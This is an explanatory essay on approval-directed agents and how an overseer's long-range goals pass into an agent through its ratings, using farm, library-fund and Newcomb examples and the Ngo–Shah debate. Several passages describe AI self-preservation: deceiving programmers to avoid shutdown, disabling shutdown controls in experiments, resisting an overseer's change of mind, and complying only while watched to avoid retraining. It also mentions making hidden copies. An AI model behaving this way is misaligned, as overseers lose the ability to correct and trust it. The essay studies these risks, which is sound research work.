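# How an overseer's long-range goals enter an approval-directed agent through its ratings

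## What is an approval-directed agent, and what was it meant to avoid?

An approval-directed agent is an AI agent that chooses each action by predicting how highly an overseer, which can be a person or a system, would rate it. The rating is for the action itself, not its outcome. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the design in 2014 as an alternative to machines that pursue goals.

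His essay *Approval directed agents* explains the idea using a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur is often unsure what Hugh would say, so it averages over the possible ratings. For example, it would choose an action certain to score 0.7 over one with an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, which has an expected rating of 0.5.

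Christiano sketched how a program might do this, given a question-answering system that can put a probability on any sentence. For each action, the program uses the system to estimate how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to be present, because Arthur works from predictions of his ratings. In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano preferred to get those predictions by supervised learning, in which people rate some actions and a system learns from these examples how they would rate others.

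A goal-directed agent ranks outcomes, estimates which action is most likely to bring about a good one, and takes that action whatever Hugh, the overseer, thinks of it. In chess, it plays the winning move even if Hugh would call it a blunder, while Arthur, the approval-directed agent, plays the move that Hugh would rate highest after studying the position. Christiano contrasted the question "what action would your owner most approve of?" with the same question asked about outcomes.

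### Why an agent's own long-range goals cause worry

Much of the concern about goal-directed machines rests on instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they help with many other aims. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones. A machine meant to cure a disease and one meant to fill a warehouse both do better with more money, more computers and no interruptions. Long-range goals make this worse because resources and survival are more useful over longer periods. An agent that cares only about the next minute has little use for them.

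Correction is one kind of interruption. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) considered an agent that maximises some measure of success and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one. Letting them make the change is a bad outcome by the agent's current measure, so the agent has an incentive to prevent it, even though it understands what they intended.

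Soares and colleagues worked through the problem in a small model. The agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent earns its ordinary task score if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. They proved that when the fixed reward is low enough, the agent does best by giving up some of its task score to make a press less likely, for instance by deceiving the programmers. When the reward is high enough, the agent does best by getting them to press the button. In this simple case the designer can balance the two incentives by setting the reward equal to the best score available without a press, but none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements for an agent that accepts correction.

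Christiano called the danger lock-in. An AI with the wrong goal might never correct the mistake by itself, and if the AI is sophisticated, the mistake may be very hard for anyone else to fix. He thought the same could happen with subtler design choices, such as an AI's starting beliefs or the theory it uses to make decisions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, does not accept that goals lead so directly to trouble. He separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that agents will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he finds that the leading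 arguments do not establish this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if survival serves one of an agent's goals, we cannot conclude that the agent is likely to pursue survival without assuming something about its other goals and how much weight each goal has.

These objections weaken the forecast of catastrophe more than the case for the mechanism. An agent with one far-off goal and nothing to weigh against it would still have the incentives that Soares and colleagues describe. It is less clear whether existing systems behave this way. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated both self-preservation and loss of control overall "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards the danger but has significant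 gaps in validity. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic computer tasks with a shortcut available, such as disabling a shutdown control, and the models took it in 5.1% of 1,680 runs.

### What changes when the overseer rates actions

Suppose Hugh tells Arthur to switch off, but Arthur calculates that it could serve him better by staying on. A machine with Hugh's welfare as its goal would have a reason to keep running. Arthur, being approval-directed, predicts which option Hugh would rate higher and switches off if that is the one. Christiano used this case in *Abstract approval-direction* to argue that willingness to accept correction follows almost immediately from the design. Hugh could still make exceptions for emergencies, but Arthur could not make them for him.

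The design also leaves more decisions open. In a situation nobody foresaw, Arthur does whatever Hugh would most approve of, so Hugh does not need to decide in advance what Arthur should do. Hugh can also rate changes to Arthur itself. If he would approve of repairing Arthur's reasoning, or of making somebody else the overseer, Arthur will make the change.

Christiano also thought that people can judge actions more easily than outcomes. Someone who gives an agent a goal for the distant future has to say which whole futures are good, and these may span billions of years and contain societies very unlike any that exist now. To rate an action well enough to guide the agent, Hugh needs to know only what the agent knows. Christiano gives the example of a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given the evidence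 Arthur has and the time Arthur has to think, but he doesn't have to find out where it actually is.

The drawback is that the weaker of Arthur and Hugh limits every decision. Arthur does not play a winning sacrifice he has found if Hugh would still call it a blunder after hours of study. Arthur also passes over a quiet move that Hugh would admire if Arthur fails to predict Hugh's reaction.

Christiano gave several reasons why Hugh might want such an agent anyway. Arthur mostly relies on predicted ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. When Hugh does rate an action, he can spend far longer on it than if he had to act himself, and he can use computers and assistants, including earlier versions of Arthur. He can also rate very small steps. In chess, he might rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore, which would then determine the final move. A system that makes many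 good small choices can be much more capable than Hugh.

Researchers still disagree about how far this helps. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Steven Byrnes (2026) defends the basic intuition but rejects iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the family of training methods Christiano hoped to use to build such agents. Byrnes describes the hope as an AI that refrains from lying to its supervisors because they would not want it to lie. He also points out a difficulty: an AI working on futuristic nanotechnology will consider plans in terms its supervisor has never heard of, and a learned imitation of that supervisor cannot evaluate those plans.

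### Act-based agents

Approval-directed agents belong to a family that Christiano named "act-based" in *Act based agents*. The family also includes imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which work out which action the user would prefer and take it. All of them serve the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what the user wants done next as a means to their further goals.

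Chess again illustrates what "short-term" means here. A player may want to castle on this move, and also to keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for the team that built the machine, and live a fulfilling life. An act-based agent attends to the shorter-term preferences in this series and leaves the longer-term ones to the person. Christiano admitted that he could not say exactly where in the series the important change happens, or what that change is.

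He acknowledged one drawback of all such agents, which is that they have only as much foresight as their users. But he thought this also helps make them robust. An agent with even a vague understanding of people can predict that its user would not approve of being killed, whereas an agent that has to infer what its user wants the distant future to be like has much more to get wrong.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

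The later debate about these agents uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to high scores. The example of a farm robot with one sack of grain in spring is enough to explain these terms.

The *state* is the robot's situation: the season, the sack, and the bare field. An *action* is something it can do there, and here it can sell the grain or sow it. The *reward* is the number it receives after each action. Selling brings a reward of 1 at once and nothing afterwards. Sowing brings 0, tending the field at the next step brings 0, and the harvest at the step after that brings 10. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains that reward defines the task, because everything the agent learns serves to increase the total.

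The *discount* is a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ (gamma), that sets how much later rewards count. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a small γ makes the agent concentrate on immediate rewards, while a large one gives the future more weight. With γ at 0.9, the harvest is worth 0.81 × 10, or 8.1, in spring, and the robot should sow. With γ at 0.3, the harvest is worth 0.9, slightly less than the 1 from selling, and with γ at 0 it is worth nothing.

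The *horizon* is the number of steps over which rewards count at all. If the robot's horizon is two steps, the harvest falls outside it and sowing is worth 0. A task with a fixed end needs no discount because its rewards add up to a finite sum. For such tasks, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) measures an action's value by the expected undiscounted total of rewards from that point on.

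That value has a name of its own, the *Q-function*. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect, after discounting, if it takes action a in state s and then carries on in its usual way:

Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. In the example, with γ at 0.9, Q is 1 for selling and 8.1 for sowing. The second figure assumes that the robot will tend the field and bring in the crop. If it usually lets the field go to weeds, sowing is worth 0. The Q-function therefore gives each action a single number that includes a forecast of everything that follows. An agent that knows these numbers doesn't need to plan any further. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) explains, when the numbers are exact and the possible actions are few enough to list, the best policy is to take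 the action with the highest Q in each state.

### A puzzle about consequences

Arthur's rule has the same form, with Hugh's rating in place of Q. This similarity matters because Christiano advised Hugh to give a higher rating to the action he expects to have better consequences, as most people would do without being told. It would not matter much if Hugh rated actions by their style or by whether they broke a rule.

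Suppose Arthur works on the farm with Hugh as its overseer. In spring, Hugh rates sowing the seed above selling it because he is thinking of the harvest. For the same reason, he rates weeding above standing idle in summer, and in autumn he rates reaping above everything else. Each time, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected rating. Together these actions produce a crop, and they make sense only as parts of one plan. Arthur never compared a future with a harvest to one without, yet it behaved as a machine with the harvest as its goal would have.

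Christiano saw that the two kinds of agent would often act alike. He wrote that when he asks himself what he wants a piece of software to do next, he very often asks what he wants the end result to be. He considered a different concern probably the most important for further research, namely whether anyone can build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed processes arising inside it. The puzzle on the farm remains even if Arthur has no such processes, because the plan comes from Hugh. Fuel, more land and a robot that nobody switches off in July would also help the harvest. If Hugh rates by consequences, he has some reason to give high ratings to steps that secure these things, and Arthur will then take those steps.

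## How do an overseer's long-range goals get into the ratings?

An overseer's long-range goals get into the ratings because anyone who rates actions by their consequences has to forecast those consequences. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano advises the overseer, Hugh, to give higher ratings to actions with better expected consequences. To do this, Hugh imagines what would follow each action and judges how good it would be. The single number he gives each action depends on everything he imagined, including events many years away.

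### The rating as a forecast

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, expressed such ratings as a formula. A simplified version is:

rating(a) = sum over all futures f of P(f | a) × V(f)

P(f | a) is the probability Hugh gives to future f if Arthur takes action a, and V(f) is how much Hugh values that future. The sum of P(f | a)V(f) over all futures is the value Hugh expects if Arthur takes that action.

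A long-range planner with Hugh's aims and beliefs would evaluate each action by multiplying the value of every possible future by its probability and adding up the results. It would then take the action with the highest total. These totals are the same as Hugh's ratings, so if Arthur predicts the ratings correctly, it takes the same action as the planner, or an equally good one if there is a tie. Arthur needs no preferences of its own about the future, because the ratings already reflect Hugh's.

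Suppose Hugh runs a fund that pays for a town library, and values the fund's survival in 20 years at 100. Arthur can either spend the money now or invest it. Spending brings benefits worth 10 at once and leaves the fund a 0.2 chance of surviving. Investing brings benefits worth only 2 at once, but the chance of survival is 0.6. Hugh's ratings are:

Spending: 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30

Investing: 2 + 0.6 × 100 = 62

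Arthur invests because the rating for investing, 62, is higher than the rating for spending, 30. It compares only these ratings and never considers what the library will be like in 20 years. If Hugh counted only the immediate benefits, he would rate spending at 10 and investing at 2, and Arthur would spend. Arthur follows the same rule in both cases, so the difference in its behaviour comes entirely from Hugh's ratings.

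### From single choices to long plans

The same thing can happen over a long series of choices. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from human judgements which already take the future into account. It uses the *optimal advantage*, which is the Q-value of an action minus the Q-value of the best action available, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. If Hugh's forecasts are right, investing has an advantage of 0, because it is the best action, and spending has an advantage of 30 − 62, or −32.

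They proved that an agent which takes the action with the highest advantage at every step follows an optimal long-range policy. It does no worse if it sets its discount to 0, which means ignoring all later scores. Some action with an advantage of 0 is always available and no action scores higher, so the agent gains nothing by accepting a lower score now in the hope of a better one later.

This only works if the judgements at different steps are consistent with each other. Christiano similarly assumed that if Hugh is coherent, the internal steps he rates highly add up to behaviour he would approve of. Suppose instead that Hugh rates investing highest every January because he expects the money to stay invested, but every June he notices the leaking roof and rates withdrawing the money highest. Arthur invests each January, withdraws each June and pays the bank a penalty for early withdrawal.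 Arthur takes the top-rated action every time, but a planner that cared about the library would not behave this way.

Engineers have relied on the foresight in human judgements for some time. TAMER, an early system from the University of Texas at Austin, learns to predict a human trainer's feedback. It then takes the action with the best predicted feedback, ignoring the action's effect on later states. Its designers' intuition was that a trainer's feedback can be a complete judgement of how desirable the behaviour is in the long run. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built the training method in *MONA* on ratings of this kind, and they expect the ratings to give an agent foresight that "makes sense to the overseer".

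Knox and colleagues think that something similar explains how developers trained chatbots such as ChatGPT. The developers first trained a model to predict which replies people prefer, and then trained the chatbot to score well on each reply separately, as if the rest of the conversation did not matter. This would be a strange way to prepare a system for long conversations if people judged each reply only by its immediate benefits, but it makes more sense if they also considered where the reply would lead. The training procedure is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the chatbots' success how people judged the replies.

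### What the agent takes over along with the aim

Arthur acts on Hugh's forecasts as well as his aim. In the library example, Hugh rates investing above spending only if he believes it gives the fund more than a 0.28 chance of survival. If a market crash leads him to lower his estimate to 0.25, he rates investing at 27 and Arthur spends the money, even though Hugh cares about the library as much as before.

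Arthur also adopts Hugh's time horizon. If Hugh looks only ten years ahead, the fund's survival in 20 years doesn't affect his ratings. He might instead discount the future gradually. At 5% a year, survival in 20 years is worth about 36 to him now, which is enough for him to rate investing above spending. At 10% a year, it is worth about 12, and he rates spending higher.

| How Hugh rates | Spending | Investing | What Arthur does |
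|---|---|---|---|
| Counts survival in full | 30 | 62 | Invests |
| Counts only immediate benefits | 10 | 2 | Spends |
| Discounts later value by 5% a year | 17.2 | 23.5 | Invests |
| Discounts later value by 10% a year | 12.4 | 9.3 | Spends |
| Gives investing a 0.25 chance of success | 30 | 27 | Spends |

Hugh's mistakes get into the ratings the same way. Suppose he has misread the terms of the investment, and the real chance of survival is 0.1. Investing is then worth only 12, and a planner with Hugh's aim and accurate beliefs would spend the money. But Arthur invests, because Hugh still rates investing at 62. Daniel Filan described this problem in episode 43 of his podcast AXRP, while discussing an argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Overseers imagine the outcome of an action and score it, so if they misjudge that imagined outcome, they reward behaviour that is bad in the long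 run.

Arthur can correct some of these mistakes. Christiano's procedure uses the rating Hugh would give if he understood the situation, and Oesterheld assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. If Arthur has read the terms correctly, the rating should reflect the actual terms. This does not help if Hugh knows the terms but reasons badly about them, or if an investment is so complicated that he cannot see how it would benefit the library. In *Act based agents*, Christiano accepts that an agent will not take an action if people can't understand how it serves their goals.

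Arthur can even adopt Hugh's theory of how to make decisions. Oesterheld showed this using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted the agent would take both.

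Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence of what the predictor did, so the expected value is $900,000 for taking only the closed box and $101,000 for taking both. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of the choice matter. The choice cannot change what is in the closed box, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more.

Oesterheld proved that if the overseer sees which boxes the agent takes but never sees the money, the agent's choice will follow the overseer's decision theory, even if the agent uses the other theory to maximise its rating. The overseer rates each action from the action alone, so under both theories the agent should pick the action with the higher rating. If the overseer waits to see the money and bases the rating on that, the choice follows the agent's own theory. The proof covers only single decisions, and Oesterheld leaves open whether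 it extends to a series. He also notes that Christiano considered it crucial for the overseer to look only at the action and not at what follows.

### Narrow and broad ratings

Overseers can consider more or less of the future, and there is no sharp line between rating an action and rating its consequences. The chess preferences in *Act based agents* range from castling on this move to having a fulfilling life.

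Suppose Arthur can either make a solid move that leads to a draw or start a risky attack. If Hugh judges the moves by their general soundness, he gives the solid move the higher rating. If he cares only about winning this game, he prefers the attack. If he is thinking about the tournament, and a draw is enough for first prize, he prefers the solid move. If he hopes that a spectacular game will help his career, he may prefer the attack. In each case Arthur receives a number for each move, which does not show which of these considerations Hugh had in mind.

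Christiano points out that people can also have preferences at a smaller scale than whole moves, about individual steps in the thinking that produces a move, such as which line of play to examine next. He does not know at what scale an agent can learn the preferences reliably, or at what scale small errors do little harm.

An overseer's short-term preferences can depend on his long-term ones, which makes it harder to keep an agent's goals narrow by asking him to rate only the next action. Act-based agents are meant to leave longer-term preferences to the person. But Hugh, the overseer, usually wants to castle in a chess game because he wants to win, and he may want to win because of what winning would do for his team. If he stopped caring about the team, he might want a different move. His long-term preferences therefore influence Arthur, the agent, through the short-term ones, even if Arthur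 has no information about them.

### Why ratings need to reflect the stakes

Christiano suggests that in simple environments Hugh can rate the best action 1 and every other action 0. This is enough if Arthur can predict exactly what Hugh will say, because Arthur then does what Hugh would have told it to do. This way of rating can be dangerous if Arthur is unsure what Hugh will say.

His example is a bridge that Arthur could drive across. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows whether it will. Hugh rates the best action 1 and the other 0, so crossing gets 1 if the bridge is sound, and turning back gets 1 if it is going to collapse. The expected rating is therefore 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for turning back, so Arthur crosses. It would do the same whether a collapse would dent the car or kill the passengers, because these ratings lead it to take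 the action most likely to be best, regardless of how bad the result could be if that choice is wrong.

One remedy is for Hugh to make his ratings reflect the size of the stakes. He might give 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for turning back and 0 for a crossing that ends in a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, which is now lower than the 0.999 for turning back. Another remedy is for Hugh to judge the action by what Arthur knew at the time. He then gives crossing a low rating even if he knows the bridge will hold, because Arthur took a risk it should not have taken. Christiano thought Hugh should probably do both, and that this would be easier if Hugh understood which possibilities Arthur was considering.

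Oesterheld's proofs rely on a rule of probability that explains why ratings based on expected value avoid the problem. If Hugh knows more than Arthur but otherwise agrees with it about the probabilities, Arthur's average of the ratings Hugh might give an action equals the value Arthur itself would expect from that action, given Hugh's aims. Ratings that only mark the best action lack this property, because they leave out how much worse the other actions are.

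The remedy also puts more of Hugh's long-range goals into the ratings. An overseer who wants an agent to be careful with something has to convey how important it is. If Hugh only marked investing as the best action, Arthur would learn that he prefers it but not by how much. From ratings of 62 and 30, Arthur learns that the fund's future matters to Hugh far more than this year's benefits. When Arthur is unsure about a later decision, it will weigh the risks to the fund accordingly.

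### Do people rate by consequences?

So far Hugh has rated every action by predicting its consequences. He could also rate actions by whether they follow a rule. Oesterheld calls such ratings "deontological", after the moral theories that judge some acts as right or wrong regardless of their consequences. Oesterheld sets them aside because designers usually care about outcomes, such as whether a car arrives on time or injures someone.

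Ngo and Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, disagreed in 2020 about how often people think this way. Shah said that people mostly follow learned habits and rules of thumb, and start predicting consequences only when they have to think about something new. His example was killing one person so that doctors can use the organs to save five others. Most people reject this intuitively, and he doubted that they do so by predicting and comparing the outcomes.

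Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, but he argued mainly that ratings have to be based on outcomes to be useful. The agents he had in mind would find new strategies, which an overseer could not judge by habit. To rate an unfamiliar action, the overseer would have to predict its results and judge them. Ngo concluded that ratings good enough to train a highly capable agent would depend on the overseer's view of the future, regardless of how people judge everyday actions.

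Shah and Ngo partly agreed. Shah accepted that an overseer would probably have to focus on consequences when training an agent more intelligent than itself. But he hoped overseers would remain more intelligent than their agents, for example by using AI systems to help them, and he expected such overseers to be able to give other kinds of feedback. Ngo accepted that rating actions comes naturally when it is clear what the agent should do. As an alternative, he suggested rewarding good steps of reasoning without working out what they would lead to, but he thought this would be very hard. Shah summed up their main disagreement as whether people can rate an action without estimating how good its consequences are.

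Even if Shah is right about habits, long-range goals can still enter the ratings through them. Christiano notes in *Approval directed agents* that someone may follow a rule of thumb without thinking about the goal that led people to adopt it. Suppose the library's trustees never spend more than a twentieth of the fund in a year, because overspending emptied an earlier fund. If Hugh gives low ratings to anything that breaks this rule, Arthur will protect the fund's future even though Hugh has made no forecast. But a rule is less flexible than a forecast. It covers only the situations its makers had in mind, so it gives Arthur no reason to look for new ways to preserve the fund.

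### Evidence from human raters

Some experiments have tested whether people consider the future when they judge behaviour. In the usual method, people compare two short stretches of behaviour and say which they prefer. Developers often assume that they prefer the one that collects more reward within the stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead prefer the one with less *regret*, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible decisions. When chance plays no part, the regret of a stretch is:

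regret = value of the starting state − (rewards collected + value of the final state)

Here the value of a state is the total reward an agent could still collect from it by acting as well as possible. The formula therefore includes the reward that could be collected after the stretch ends.

The researchers illustrate the difference with two cars moving at high speed near a brick wall. One is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it yet, so it has lost no reward. The other has just escaped a crash but lost some reward by scraping the wall. If people counted only the rewards so far, they would prefer the first car, but the researchers expect most people to prefer the second because it is now safe. Under regret, a mistake also remains a mistake if it turns out well by luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket is normally a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

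People who had learned a task in a simple grid-like world gave their preferences between stretches of behavior. Regret predicted these preferences better than the total reward within each stretch did. Agents trained on the assumption that people judge by regret also tended to behave more like people wanted them to.

This supports Ngo's view that judgements of actions include the future, but it does not settle the dispute. The task had a clear goal and no element of chance, which made forecasting fairly easy. The experiment also didn't measure how people made their choices. Someone who prefers the escaped car may have thought about what happens next, or may just be used to steering away from walls. The habits Shah describes could produce the same preferences in familiar situations, and the dispute is mainly about unfamiliar ones.

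Designers can also influence how people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to shift people towards judging by reward so far or by regret. In one task, a vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. A short stretch in which the vehicle picks up a coin can score higher than one in which it drives towards the goal, even if driving towards the goal is the better decision.

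In one experiment, researchers showed people the calculated reward or regret for each stretch. In another, they trained people to use one of the two measures. Both methods brought people's choices close to the measure the researchers wanted. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only in some cases. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers trained people to use a measure and then asked them to apply it to a new task. People failed to do this for one of the measures, possibly because the process was too tiring. A designer therefore has some control over how far ahead overseers look, but training for one kind of work may not always carry over to another.

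Raters may also think about the effects of the rating itself. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people changed their answers when they believed a learning system would be trained on them. Some went against their own judgement to teach the system norms they wanted it to have. In the library example, Hugh might mark down some harmless overspending because he does not want Arthur to get into the habit. His rating would then depend partly on how he wants Arthur to behave later, which is another long-range goal.

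People can also hold to a principle whatever the consequences. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes argues that people who take pride in a virtue such as honesty sometimes act on it even when they are confident nobody will ever find out. He distinguishes this from planning to win other people's approval. His point is about people's own actions, but Hugh could apply the same kind of principle to Arthur's actions.

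In practice, an overseer may combine forecasts with principles. Suppose a donor gave money to the library on the condition that the fund would spend it this year, and Hugh takes 40 points off any action that breaks this promise. His rating for investing falls from 62 to 22, which is below his rating for spending, so Arthur spends the money. But if Hugh valued the fund's survival at 1,000 instead of 100, he would rate spending at 210 and investing at 562, even after the deduction, and Arthur would break the promise. Hugh would have to rule out breaking the promise altogether to make sure Arthur kept it however much Hugh cared about the distant future.

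## How does a goal taken from the overseer differ from a goal of the agent's own?

An agent serves a goal taken from its overseer only while the overseer wants it to, but it would keep pursuing a goal of its own after the overseer changed his mind. The two are hard to tell apart because they can lead to the same actions for years. An agent, Arthur, will invest a library's money if its overseer, Hugh, would rate investing highly, and it will also invest if it simply wants the library to survive. Training does not determine which of these motives Arthur has, even when developers score one action at a time.

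### Training horizon and thinking horizon

Ngo argued in 2020 that one-step training, which reinforces an action only by its own immediate score, can still produce agents that think more than one step ahead. He compared an agent trained on ordinary rewards, where each action gets credit for everything that follows, with an agent that receives a single rating for each action. The ratings equal the Q-values, so they already include the later rewards. Planning helps the first agent reach rewards, and it helps the second just as much, because an action's Q-value depends on the same future events.

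Ngo also gave a formula that turns any set of ratings into rewards that make the same behaviour best:

reward for an action = its rating − γ × (highest rating available at the next step)

In the earlier farm example, with γ at 0.9, a far-sighted overseer would rate sowing at 8.1 in spring, tending at 9 in summer and reaping at 10 in autumn. The formula gives sowing a reward of 8.1 − 0.9 × 9, or 0, and tending a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10, also 0. Reaping's reward equals its rating of 10 because nothing follows it. These are the farm robot's original rewards.

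Shah accepted this point, though he defended one-step training on other grounds. He added that training a generally intelligent system one step at a time doesn't make it particularly likely to think short-sightedly. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agreed. He thought the label "short-sighted" meant little for training that doesn't add up scores over time, because a far-sighted reasoner can supply the scores.

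How much Arthur has to plan depends on how familiar the situation is. If every spring is alike, Arthur can remember that Hugh rates sowing highly. In a drought, Hugh's rating will depend on whether the crop can survive until autumn, so Arthur has to work that out to predict the rating. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, made a similar point about machines that imitate people. He argued that a machine seemingly has to do the same sort of reasoning as a person with a goal to predict what that person would do in a new situation.

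The reverse mismatch can also occur, where an agent's formal objective is long-range but its behaviour is not. Shah noted in 2019 that, in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, an agent's objective is to maximise its reward for the rest of time, but the agents of that period mostly repeated behaviour that had worked before.

Planning for a result is also different from wanting it. A forecaster who works out where a storm will land doesn't hope it lands there. Similarly, Arthur might trace the library's finances over 20 years just to predict what Hugh would say about this year's budget.

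### Three motives behind the same ratings

Suppose Arthur has learned to invest the library's money every year, and Hugh has rated this highly each time. Arthur may be doing whatever Hugh would now rate highly, in which case its goal is borrowed from Hugh. Or Arthur may have a goal of its own. It may want the library fund to survive regardless of what Hugh thinks, or it may want the balance on the fund's bank statement to be as large as possible, because the balance went up whenever Arthur earned a high rating.

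An agent with a borrowed goal is guided by what the overseer would think of an action now, even if the action would win praise later. Byrnes gives the example of Alex, who admires Hugh for prizing honesty. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking him honest, and Hugh would later praise him for it. But Alex imagines what Hugh would think of the trick today, and this puts him off. An agent that wanted high ratings from Hugh by any means would have a goal of its own, and a reason to influence him.

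The two goals Arthur might have of its own can also lead to different actions. Suppose a bank offers an excellent rate on an account from which the library can never withdraw. Arthur will move the money there if it wants a large balance, but not if it wants the library to survive. If nobody offers such an account during training, the ratings cannot distinguish between the two goals.

Evan Hubinger, who took part in the 2020 discussion, pointed out that a model which imitates another agent will copy its odd habits, whereas a model pursuing the same reward directly will not. If Hugh gives a low rating to any payment made on a Friday, an Arthur that follows his ratings will avoid Friday payments. An Arthur that cares only about the fund has no reason to avoid them, so it will sometimes earn lower ratings, and training will push it towards following Hugh. This pressure is weak if Hugh has few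 quirks, and it disappears if Arthur learns to respect them to avoid correction.

Another participant asked Hubinger what would make training favour a model that tries to match its overseer over one that has adopted the overseer's goal. Shah replied that he, Ngo and Demski all saw benefits in short-sighted thinking but doubted that one-step training would produce it. Their doubt applies to borrowed goals too, because several different motives may earn an agent high ratings in the cases it has met so far.

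### What happens when the overseer changes his mind

In a 2019 discussion with Wei Dai and others, Shah suggested a way to tell the motives apart. Suppose his AI assistant is pursuing goal X because he is, and when he starts to pursue goal Y, the assistant does the same. Shah thought that such an assistant was directed at whatever goal he had and never really at X, and this seemed to him "distinctly less goal-directed".

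In the library example, Hugh might decide that the town needs a mobile library this year more than a fund in 20 years. An Arthur that follows Hugh's ratings expects him to rate spending highly, so it buys the mobile library. An Arthur that wants the fund to survive still prefers to invest. It also has a reason to stop Hugh from carrying out his new plan, as does an Arthur that wants a large balance.

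The result also depends on whether Arthur is still learning. One participant asked Shah whether "agent" meant the finished product of training or a system that keeps training. The participant argued that if developers train a model to imitate someone pursuing X and then freeze it, the model will probably go on pursuing X after the person has moved on to Y. Shah agreed and said he meant the system that keeps training.

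A frozen approval-directed agent can still change its behavior if it receives news about its overseer. Arthur's way of predicting ratings may be fixed, but if it reads Hugh's announcement about the van, it can predict different ratings than it did last year. Without access to such news, it will keep choosing actions that Hugh would have rated highly during training.

| What moves Arthur | Frozen after training | Still learning from Hugh |
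|---|---|---|
| What Hugh would now rate highly | Buys the van if it can learn that Hugh has changed his mind | Buys the van |
| The fund's survival | Keeps investing | Has a reason to resist, but new ratings may retrain it |
| A large balance | Keeps investing | Has a reason to resist, but new ratings may retrain it |

Continued training can therefore make the whole system follow Hugh even if the agent inside it has a goal of its own, but only while Hugh controls the training. Such an agent, if it understood its position, might buy the van to avoid being retrained and wait for a better chance to rebuild the fund. A single switch is therefore weak evidence that the agent's goal is borrowed, particularly if the agent knows somebody is watching.

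An agent may also change its goal without being told. Hugh's reason for preferring the van might be a deeper aim, such as getting more people to read. If Arthur has learned how Hugh reasons from that aim, it may predict his change of mind before he announces it. This still counts in Arthur's favour under Shah's test, provided Arthur would also drop the deeper aim if Hugh did.

### Whose instrumental goals does the agent take on?

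Wei Dai doubted that an imitator of a goal-directed person could be less goal-directed than the person. Another participant suggested that it would be about as goal-directed as a human. Shah thought it would be less goal-directed, because it would be unsure what the person would do and would get its goals from them. He predicted that such agents would be less likely than humans to seek survival and resources for themselves.

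The participant then asked whether the agent would take on the human's instrumental goals, "just not extra ones for yourself". Shah answered that if the agent had seen the person acquire a resource, it would acquire that resource in the same way. It would take a new kind of resource only if it was confident that the person would, and otherwise it might look for more evidence first.

Suppose Hugh raises money every spring, keeps a reserve and insures the building. Arthur will do these things too, because Hugh rates them highly. A machine whose own goal was the fund's survival would also have a reason to make hidden copies of itself, so that nobody could interrupt its work. Arthur, which follows Hugh's ratings, would make copies only if it expected Hugh to approve. Hugh might approve of an ordinary backup, since Arthur is no use to the library if it breaks.

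A list of permitted resources can't separate Hugh's instrumental goals from extra ones, because Arthur could control a great deal of money and computing power without wanting any of it for itself. Mistaken ratings are also a danger, since Hugh could give high ratings to gains in power that he would reject if he understood them better.

Shah's answer assumed a learner that knows when it is unsure and can resolve its doubts by watching or asking the person. He admitted that the imitation methods of the time did not work this way. An agent trained with them would extrapolate somehow when it encountered an unfamiliar resource, and might take it, leave it alone or burn it.

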